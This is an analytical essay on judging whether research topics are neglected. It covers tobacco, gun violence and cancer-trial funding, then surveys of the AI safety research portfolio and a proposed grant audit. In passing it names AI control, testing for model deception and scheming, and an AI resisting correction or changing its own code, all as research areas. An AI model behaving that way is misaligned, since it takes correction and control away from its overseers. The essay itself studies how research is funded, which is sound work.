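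Internal records can reveal more about why a subject is missing from a portfolio. Five tobacco companies funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Bero told the National Academies workshop that none of the centre's peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. They dealt with subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air. The centre also paid for projects without peer review, which did focus on second-hand smoke. Their results did not appear in the scientific literature but turned up in court cases. The companies evidently considered second-hand smoke important and feasible to study, so its absence from the peer-reviewed projects can't be explained by a belief that it was unimportant or too difficult.

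### Before and after a political shock

In 1996 the US Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress later applied similar restrictions to other agencies, including the NIH. The wording did not ban research on guns, but many researchers and officials treated the subject as too risky.

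Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, used death rates from 2004 to 2014 to predict federal funding and the number of papers from 2004 to 2015 for 30 leading causes of death in the United States. They fitted the predictions on logarithmic scales, as in the studies of NIH spending. For gun violence, they predicted $1.4 billion in funding and 38,897 papers. It had $22 million (1.6 percent of the prediction) and 1,738 papers (4.5 percent). Relative to its death rate, gun violence was the least-studied of the 30 causes.

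Falls received even less funding than gun violence, which was second lowest, though Congress had passed no amendment about falls. Stark and Shah note that injury research in general gets little support, so part of the shortfall for guns probably has nothing to do with gun politics. But a general lack of interest in injuries cannot explain why guns were studied so much less than road accidents, which are also injuries and killed a similar number of people. Figures that The Trace (2017) reported from the study work out to about 108 papers for every 1,000 road deaths and 5 for every 1,000 gun deaths.

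The study's best-known comparison is less reliable. Stark and Shah wrote that guns killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but that gun violence research received 0.7 percent as much funding. They took their figure of 391,000 sepsis deaths over the eleven years from death certificates. The Trace cites a CDC estimate, based on other data, of 168,000 to 381,000 deaths in a single year. The true toll could be roughly 5 to 11 times the number they used, in which case much of the apparent funding advantage of sepsis research would disappear. Stark told The Trace that in hindsight he would perhaps have emphasised road accidents. The error matters less for the regression because sepsis is only one of its 30 points.

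Stark and Shah looked at a single period, so they also could not show that research fell behind after 1996. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues (2013) had compared papers on guns and young people with papers on other leading causes of death, before and after the amendment. According to Stark and Shah, that study found that gun papers increased less than expected between 1991 and 2010. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found two periods of growth separated by a decade-long decline that began around 2000.

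The timing fits, but the decline affected the social and behavioural sciences as well as the clinical and life sciences. If a loss of health funding were the only cause, the decline should have been smaller among social scientists with other funding. The amendment may have frightened people it did not apply to, or interest may have faded in all these fields as gun homicides fell in the 1990s.

The return of federal money provides a second test. Officials clarified the amendment's meaning in 2013, after which small grants began, and Congress restored dedicated funding in 2020 (Medical Xpress, 2024). According to HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding*, the number of clinical trials rose by 90 percent between 2017–19 and 2020–22, and the number of papers by 86 percent. So researchers were able and willing to do at least part of the missing work.

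The new grants cannot explain all of this growth. Papers usually appear years after a grant, and 47 percent of the papers reviewed, which went back to 1985, had no funding. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which could have attracted researchers by itself. A useful comparison would be the growth in research on road accidents over the same years.

*Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares studies funded by health agencies with those funded by the National Institute of Justice. The Institute, which funds research on crime, continued to support gun research throughout the restrictions on health agencies. In papers going back to 1985, suicide was a subject of 57 percent of the health agencies' studies but only 7 percent of the Institute's. For accidental shootings the figures were 23 and 5 percent. If the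 amendment caused the gap, research on suicide and accidents should have suffered most, because the remaining funder rarely paid for it. Counting papers on each type of injury year by year would test this more convincingly than another total for the whole field.

Lin and colleagues also found that five federal agencies together spent about $53.7 million a year on gun research from 2020 to 2022. (The paper's text gives $536,600, but the amounts in its table add up to $53.7 million.) Stark and Shah's prediction works out to about $117 million a year. The two studies counted funding differently, but a rough comparison suggests that gun research went from receiving under 2 percent of its predicted funding to a little under half.

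Estimates of spending in the low-funding years also differ. The Trace (2024) puts the average at less than $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015, while Stark and Shah's $22 million works out to $1.8 million a year. Stark and Shah may have included different agencies, or more studies in which guns were a side issue. Both figures are far below $117 million.

Layoffs under the Trump administration have since begun another test. The University of Michigan reports that the CDC's violence prevention division had lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff after the layoffs. If a lack of federal support had been holding research back, research should slow again after a few years, especially on the subjects that depend most on the CDC.

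### Predicting the gap from an incentive

Analysts can avoid explaining a gap after the fact if they start with an incentive and work out which research it should discourage. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) did this for cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for one when they discover a drug, long before they can sell it. A long trial therefore leaves fewer years in which the company can charge a high price. Managers may also care too much about quick profits. Both incentives should lead companies to avoid drugs that take a long time to test.

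Trials take longer when patients live longer, because researchers usually have to show that a drug improves survival. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company-funded trial in patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body took three years. A trial in patients with early, localised cancer, funded by the US National Cancer Institute, took 18 years. If the incentive to run shorter trials matters, we would expect companies to run fewer trials for patients who are likely to survive.

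Budish and colleagues matched a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, each defined by type of cancer and usually by stage.

| Patients or purpose | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Not measured, but generally poor | 17,679 |
| Spread to distant parts of the body | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
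| Localised | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life they lost.

Early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators often accept blood counts and related measures as evidence that a drug works. Companies can run short trials for these cancers, even if patients live for many years, because they do not have to wait for deaths. If treating patients with good prospects were scientifically harder, blood cancers should show the same shortage of trials, but they did not. Budish and colleagues estimate that a survival rate 10 percentage points higher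 went with about 11 percent fewer trials for other cancers but about 12 percent more for blood cancers.

Blood cancers had more trials than other cancers only where the quicker measure saved time, as we would expect if the incentive caused the difference. They had no more trials for patients with very poor survival, whose trials are short anyway. This makes it less likely that blood cancers had more trials because they are easier to study for some unrelated reason. Survival also improved more for blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, which is evidence that the extra research was worth doing.

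However, shorter trials appeal to everyone, including governments that want to help patients soon, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private sponsors. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials, and with a further 4.4 percent decrease for privately funded ones. Of about 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded. The pattern was similar for the six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer, since each relied either on publicly funded trials or on an outcome that could be measured sooner than cancer or survival.

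The register listed no sponsor for about half the trials, so the public–private comparison is reliable only if those trials resemble the rest in relevant ways. Public funders may also have chosen long trials because companies avoided them, in which case the extra 4.4 percent overstates how differently the two would behave on their own. An 18-year trial probably costs much more than a three-year one, so the gap in money could be considerably smaller than the gap in the number of trials.

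The data also cannot separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers. The distinction matters for closing the gap, because starting the patent clock when a drug goes on sale would reduce only the patent effect. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits. They value this loss at $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Some of it comes from the delay itself and would occur even if companies had no bias against long projects.

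### A graded standard of evidence

What an analyst may claim about a gap should depend on how much of this evidence is available.

| Evidence | Claim it permits | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| A gap on one yardstick | The topic gets less research than this standard implies | Whether the standard is right, and all the rival explanations |
| A gap on several yardsticks | The topic is understudied by each of these standards | Why |
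| A persistent gap that follows an interest | The topic is probably subject to systematic neglect, which this interest helps to explain | Whether anyone intended it |
| Testimony or documents of avoidance | Particular people avoided this research for a particular reason | How much of the gap they account for |

Yardsticks count as separate evidence only if they rely on different data. Death rates and DALYs both depend on recorded causes of death, so an error like the one for sepsis could distort both. A ranking by patients would be a better second yardstick. It would also show that someone outside the research agenda wants the work. The definition of undone science requires this, and an incentive cannot establish it.

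Research on falls reaches the lowest grade because Stark and Shah found a large gap relative to deaths but did not test what caused it. Research on early-stage cancer reaches the third grade because the shortage follows an incentive and disappears where the incentive is weaker. Budish and colleagues also spoke informally to venture capitalists, who said that the fixed patent term affects investment, but this is weak evidence of avoidance.

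The evidence on gun violence research is stronger on the cause of the gap than on its measurement. Stark and Shah measured the gap only against deaths, though they expect it to be wider in years of life lost, because gun violence disproportionately affects the young. On the cause, there is also direct testimony from the researcher Emmy Betz, who recalls in Axios' *Gun injury research gains steam* (2021) that when she started out twelve years earlier, well-meaning mentors advised against studying gun violence. One such account proves little about the size of the gap, but it is evidence that senior people steered a young scientist away from the subject while the restrictions were in force.

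Testimony and documents do not replace the other grades of evidence. A memo may record a plan that failed, or a sensible decision to avoid dangerous work. Kempner's respondents dropped some studies, which is evidence of avoidance even where nobody has measured a gap. But without a measurement, an analyst cannot tell whether other researchers did the work instead.

A lack of documents showing that people avoided a topic is also weak evidence that nobody did, because most funders have never had to release their files. Bero told the National Academies workshop that the tobacco industry's plans to influence scientific standards became public only after litigation forced companies to release their files.

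## What existing surveys show about the AI safety portfolio

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, but researchers disagree about which harms it should cover. Some would cover mainly future disasters, such as an AI system that people can no longer control. Others would also include biased hiring software and chatbots that invent facts. Several groups have mapped the field by counting papers, polling experts or adding up grants, and they disagree about what it neglects. Most of them measured how much research exists without comparing it with an independent benchmark.

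### Papers from AI companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the publications of five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities. It concluded that company research increasingly concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and neglects what happens once people use the model.

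They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, where they searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from Anthropic's website, and they also collected papers from OpenAI's website. They then kept only the papers that matched a second search for words such as "safety", "bias", "control" and "testing", which removed about half. Finally, they used an OpenAI model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts, which excluded most of the papers and left 1,178 on safety and reliability.

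An OpenAI model also assigned each paper one of eight labels, and these labels partly determine the conclusion. The label "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" covers deception by models, so a study of how a released chatbot deceives its users could count as pre-deployment work. Strauss and colleagues also treat testing and evaluation as mostly pre-deployment. When they had two AI models check those papers, the models classified about 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantively with systems in use.

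The researchers also ran a separate keyword search for eight risky areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. The search covered all of the companies' generative AI papers, only about a sixth of which concerned safety. Yet the researchers' own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), claims that 96 percent of companies' "safety" output stops before deployment. The published table also gives the share of matching papers that were safety research. Those shares imply that about 114 of the 693 safety papers, or roughly one in six, covered a risky area (after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions). That figure combines companies and universities, and it would be lower if some papers matched two areas.

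The keywords also only roughly identify papers that study AI in use. The search for medical papers looked for hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so it would miss an abstract that mentions only doctors and patients. It would also include a paper that tests an unreleased model on hospital records. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and known risks, and had no access to companies' internal monitoring. Some of the gap may therefore be in what companies publish as papers rather than in what they study.

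To judge which research is needed, they suggest looking at lawsuits, such as those over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Lawsuits are independent of the research literature, as a measure of its gaps must be. But lawsuits arise only after someone has suffered a harm and can identify whom to sue, so this measure would miss disasters that have not happened yet.

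Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) blame commercial pressure and concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) in *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, the journal version. Commercial pressure alone is a weak explanation for the keyword result, because universities don't sell chatbots and still devoted only 6 percent of their papers to the risky areas. Universities may instead lack the data, since companies hold the records of how people use their models and outside researchers can rarely see them.

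### Two approaches with no company papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers first listed eleven research approaches, using existing research agendas and expert advice. Like the lists of genes and chemicals, this list let them find approaches that had no papers.

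Better ways of training models on human feedback accounted for 39 percent of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, accounted for 24 percent. Two approaches had no papers: multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from AI systems interacting with one another, and control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer.

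These zeros applied only to three companies, and researchers elsewhere were already working on both approaches. The count was also sensitive to errors in the search. A mistake in the code initially left out relevant papers, and Delaney and colleagues had to publish a corrected version.

Both approaches have since grown. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has endorsed control. A catalogue of technical work from December 2024 to November 2025 lists 22 outputs on control, 12 on theory for aligning multiple AIs and 12 on tools for aligning them. In 2026 Google DeepMind and four other funders offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

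Delaney and colleagues had tried to predict such changes by considering whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, or "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them). Google DeepMind's part in the funding call suggests they were too pessimistic about multi-agent safety, although paying outside researchers takes less commitment than setting up a team.

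Where analysts look for papers also affects which approaches seem neglected. A language model identified 2,328 AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and mid-2026. Only nine were about control. The catalogue, which includes preprints and online posts, lists more than twice as many for a single year.

### What experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues measured demand directly by inviting 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Of these researchers, 53 rated at least one area. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

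Respondents chose fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions.

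| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
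| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 74 | Why very large networks can still generalise | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The mathematics of optimisation | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The exact ranks mean little with so few ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its score would have been 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. The broad pattern is more reliable. Testing and monitoring fill most of the top places, while the bottom three areas all concern the theory of how neural networks learn. The area of monitoring AI agents had nine ratings per question, and its raters agreed unusually strongly.

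Multiplying the two ratings also lowers the rank of important work that costs more than $10 million. Access control, which protects AI systems from unauthorised use, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and suggest larger, longer programmes for them.

The other 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. They include all six areas on fairness, all five on ethics, all five on privacy and all four on accountability. The researchers sent invitations fairly evenly across fields, but the responses were uneven. A reader who sees only the ranking could easily conclude that experts do not care about these 20 areas, when too few experts rated them to tell. Even with more ratings, they might have scored low because of the definition of severe harm, since software that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants may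 never cause 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

A high score does not show that an area is neglected either, because the survey did not measure how much work each area already gets. Comparing the scores with the 80 company papers gives a rough idea of which areas are neglected. All the areas in the survey's multi-agent category ranked in the top 30, and the companies had published nothing on multi-agent safety. By both measures this is a gap, at least before mid-2024. Human feedback was the companies' largest subject, but one method within it, training models on feedback from other AIs, ranked 69th. Experts may think the method has little value, or that it already has so much funding that another $10 million would make little difference.

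Whether a research area looks neglected depends on how broadly it is defined. Interpretability made up about a quarter of the company papers, so as a single category it looks well covered. But experts ranked the validation and practical use of interpretability methods 13th and the analysis of individual features and circuits inside models only 60th, and they disagreed strongly about the value of that analysis. A company could therefore publish a lot on interpretability and still neglect the part experts ranked higher.

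### Who pays and who does the work

Manifund, which runs a platform for funding projects, keeps a list of the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
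| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Five smaller funders | 7 | 78 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of the 2025 total and would provide 54 percent in 2026, so its choices largely determine which philanthropic projects go ahead. Its 2025 share would be 67 percent without the $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which also covers risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's public grants list is incomplete and omits, for example, a $160 million grant announced in July 2026.

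Treating the funders as separate understates how much of the funding depends on a few donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. If Moskovitz decided a topic wasn't worth studying, that topic could lose support from both funders.

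The totals also count some money twice. Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has its own row in Manifund's list because it now makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund's platform in 2025, and that money may appear under both names. Manifund does not expect the overlaps to change the overall picture much.

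The 2026 figures are less certain because many are plans. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers other causes, including animal welfare. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring materials it has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

These totals leave out government programmes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and they don't show which topics the money supports. A breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants by cause shows that about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million, or 86 percent, went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. An analyst assigned each organisation to causes based on its website and, where an organisation worked on several, took the midpoint between a low and a high estimate. But the breakdown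 has only one category for AI, so it doesn't distinguish control projects from interpretability projects.

Estimates of the number of people in the field have similar problems. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022, according to a count based mainly on organisations' websites. About 600 did technical research, and the others worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. Only two organisations on the technical list specialised in control and another two in multi-agent alignment, with 11 people between the two organisations in each case.

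However, this count gave each organisation only one specialism. All 40 people listed at Anthropic appear under interpretability, about a third of that category's total, so anyone there who worked on another approach is miscategorised. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Many academics are missing because they work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

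The count includes 85 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. But the catalogue of technical research estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on adjusting models' behaviour by training them on their outputs. The catalogue's compilers regard this work as a form of alignment, but companies also use it to make chatbots helpful enough to sell. Including or excluding these people changes the total more than any error in the list would.

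Comparing funding with papers from the same year can also be misleading. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which covers 323 events in 18 research directions from 2005 to mid-2026, reports that funding and research attention rarely align and that one tends to follow the other by years. A topic might therefore have plenty of funding and few papers because its researchers have just started.

### How the definition of safety changes the gaps

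A broad definition of AI safety can make concern about advanced AI look like a small part of the field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked by citations to 11 influential ones, screened the combined set and kept 383. They sorted these by eight types of risk. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes an AI system resisting correction or changing its own code.

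This result depends on how the review searched as well as on what the field studies. The search term "robust" brings in many papers on making classifiers more reliable. The review also left out most preprints and all posts on online forums, where many researchers concerned about advanced AI publish. The search ended in November 2023, so it missed most of the work on today's language models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. Their main aim was to show that AI safety includes more than existential risk, which did not require a complete count.

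*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defined "AI safety" much more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It defined "AI ethics" as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination and loss of privacy. A language model gave each of 69,290 papers from ten conferences exactly one label. The share labelled AI safety grew from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

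Silva and Oduro found that 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. The labels produce some of this difference, because a paper mainly about harm to people belongs under ethics by definition. Silva and Oduro call these definitions their main design decision. They also found a difference between conferences that would remain however they divided safety from ethics. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences, where they made up about 8 percent of all papers, compared with 0.2 percent at the other seven conferences.

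In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) counted discrimination, harmful content and factual errors as AI safety topics. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and classed roughly 12 percent as safety research, compared with Silva and Oduro's 6.4 percent. The two collections of papers differ somewhat, but the difference in definitions probably accounts for much of the gap.

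Research on bias shows how this affects claims of neglect.

| Study | Where research on bias belongs | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Under ethics, apart from safety | Eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race |
| Strauss and colleagues | One of eight kinds of safety research | Much more prominent in university research than in company research |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Within safety, together with hate speech | One of the two largest safety topics |
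| O'Brien and colleagues | A field within reliability and security | Too few ratings to score |

These findings can all be true because the surveys counted different things. Strauss and colleagues counted companies' papers but excluded system cards. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven AI developers, including system cards, and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a prominent concern from the start. Companies may test models for bias before release but publish little research on bias. Chalkidis and Søgaard also counted any discussion of a topic, whether or not the company acted on it.

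Two of the surveys use different terms for the same research in different versions. The journal version of Strauss and colleagues' study describes the same 1,178 papers as research on "risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability". O'Brien and colleagues' *Expert Survey* uses "reliability and security" for its 105 research areas, while a conference abstract of it uses "safety and security". A search for only "safety" could find one version of a study and miss the other.

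AI safety and ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used two keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. About 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and the rest both. The study found that 83.1 percent of collaborations linked researchers from the same field. But 51 percent of the researchers in its network had work that matched both lists, so the fields overlap more than one would expect from the collaboration figure alone.

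Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this dependence comes from how co-authorship works in general. Chains of up to five links connected only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, which is better evidence of a divide. An analyst who finds experts through their colleagues could easily hear from only one camp.

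Surveys can disagree about whether a topic is neglected even when both count it as part of AI safety. Strauss and colleagues list misinformation and invented facts among the neglected areas, while Chalkidis and Søgaard found that false and misleading information was one of the two largest topics. The two surveys used different keywords and sources, and they also judged neglect differently. Chalkidis and Søgaard compared topics with one another, while Strauss and colleagues compared the number of papers with the seriousness of the harm, a standard by which even the largest topic can have too few papers.

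Some gaps appear even when surveys use different definitions. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to AI or on the relationships people form with it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only ten papers from 2025 on threats to thinking and mental health, including two on addiction and none on people losing skills because they rely on AI. They suggest that such papers are rare because these harms are hard to detect in a single conversation, regulations emphasise other harms, and companies have little to gain from discouraging use. They also suggest that researchers prefer problems that lead to quick publications and that universities follow the industry's agenda. These explanations are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say they relied heavily on their own perceptions.

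Both studies also missed much of the research that might fill this gap. Strauss and colleagues covered eleven institutions, and Chalkidis and Søgaard covered AI conferences, so neither would count work on chatbot addiction that appeared in, for example, a psychology journal. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite studies that link heavy reliance on AI to addiction and cognitive decline. The gap is therefore clearest among people who build and test AI systems, who may need to act on such findings even if others produce them.

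## How to audit an AI safety funding portfolio

An auditor could compare an AI safety funder's grants with independent standards and collect the projects the funder turned down, which existing surveys mostly did not do. Researchers have used most of the steps in such an audit separately in other fields, but nobody appears to have combined them to audit an AI safety portfolio.

| Step | What the auditor does | Where people have used the method |
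|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes the list of grants and the list of topics before counting anything | Human genes, industrial chemicals |
| 2 | Has two people assign every grant to a topic separately | Statements of ignorance in biomedical papers |
| 3 | Chooses several yardsticks | Disease burden, patients' priorities |
| 4 | Calculates the gap on each yardstick | NIH spending by disease |
| 5 | Collects rejected and abandoned projects | The survey of researchers whose NIH grants Congress questioned |
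| 6 | Tests rival explanations | Trials of cancer drugs |
| 7 | Publishes the findings with the funder's reply | Government audits of public agencies |

### Fixing the grants and topics first

An auditor who has already seen the counts can make a gap appear or disappear by redefining the topics, perhaps without meaning to. It is safer to write the rules down before counting and leave a dated copy with someone else. The rules should cover the period, the funders, what counts as a grant, the definition of each topic, the benchmarks, and how large a gap must be for the audit to report it.

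An auditor needs the funder's own ledger as it stood on a stated date, because public grant data can be incomplete and can change after publication. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, while its public database shows $324 million for its whole AI fund. The database also lacks a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a non-profit best known for its work on control. An auditor who relied on the database could report a shortage of money for control that the funder had already addressed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published total for its main 2026 round fell by about $1.4 million within two weeks.

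The topics can shift too. The catalogue of technical safety work described earlier divided the field into "control" and "understanding" in 2024. In 2025 it switched to "black-box" work, which treats a model as sealed, and "white-box" work, which looks inside it, and added a section on multi-agent safety. Its *Methodology* says that the categories are specific to that year. Someone comparing the two editions could mistake a new heading for new research.

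The compilers also tried to have an AI system derive categories from the papers, with poor results. Even good categories derived this way would miss topics with no grants, so the list of topics should come from outside the portfolio. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good place to start. Its makers collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found that most of them fitted into 24 groups (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

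The repository lists risks, but many grants pay for an approach, such as interpretability, that might reduce several risks or none. The auditor therefore needs a second list, of approaches, and a table linking approaches to risks. The catalogue's compilers did something similar when they recorded their best guess about which alignment problem each line of research would help solve. Because these links are guesses, the auditor should settle them in advance, along with everything else.

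### Coding every grant twice

Two people should then separately assign the grants to topics, without knowing which topics anyone expects to be neglected. Language models can help. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used them to compare 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial filings, but warns that they may misread the texts. In compiling the catalogue, a language model's first pass systematically left out relevant work, and the links were eventually checked by hand.

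Coders usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of grants on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck, if each assigned topics at random in the same proportions. Suppose that two people code 200 grants and agree on 190. If the three largest areas hold 45, 30 and 20 percent of the grants, $p_e$ is about 0.33 and $\kappa$ is above 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent. Yet one coder may have put four grants in the smallest area and the other only one of those four. Overall agreement says almost nothing about a tiny category, and the tiny categories are what the audit is for. Every grant that either coder placed in a small area deserves a third reading.

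Coders also need a rule for grants with several purposes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, recorded one main failure for each incident, so it could not count other contributing failures. Similarly, if coders gave a single topic to a grant for an organisation's general costs, they would not count the other topics it funds. It is better to split the grant by how staff spend their time, if the organisation will provide the figures.

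### Yardsticks for AI risk

AI safety has no common unit of harm like the DALY. Some of the harms that worry funders have not happened, and nobody keeps a full register of those that have.

Two expert surveys imply very different dollar values per death. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold for severe harm of 100 deaths or $10 billion, which equates one death with $100 million. Saeri and colleagues gave more than a million deaths or $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm, which works out to $100,000 per death. Neither group meant to put a price on a life, but anyone who combines their ratings on one scale is mixing values that differ by a factor of a thousand.

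Expert ratings are still probably the nearest substitute for a measure of burden. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to have 272 experts rate the repository's 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could see one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own. They thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, the most severe harms of the next five years would come from AI with dangerous capabilities and from races between developers or states. Both scored 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for the first and 16.6 percent for the second, with overlapping confidence intervals.

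Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures describe what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The five-point scale also compresses the differences between risks. If an auditor allocated grants in proportion to average severity, no risk could get more than about 3.5 times as many as another, whereas in the older NIH figures depression had over 400 times the DALYs of tuberculosis. Comparing grants against such a narrow range of scores makes small topics look neglected and large ones overfunded almost automatically.

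A severe risk does not always call for research. A race between states may need a treaty more than it needs another paper. The scale also does not suit every grant. The experts rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the scale had no category for harm to an AI system, and several experts said they were unsure how to use it. An auditor therefore could not fairly use these ratings to judge a funder such as Macroscopic, which supports work on AI welfare. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance and social research out of their ranking, so it cannot show whether a funder makes too few policy grants.

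Incident databases record harms that people have reported, mostly in the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

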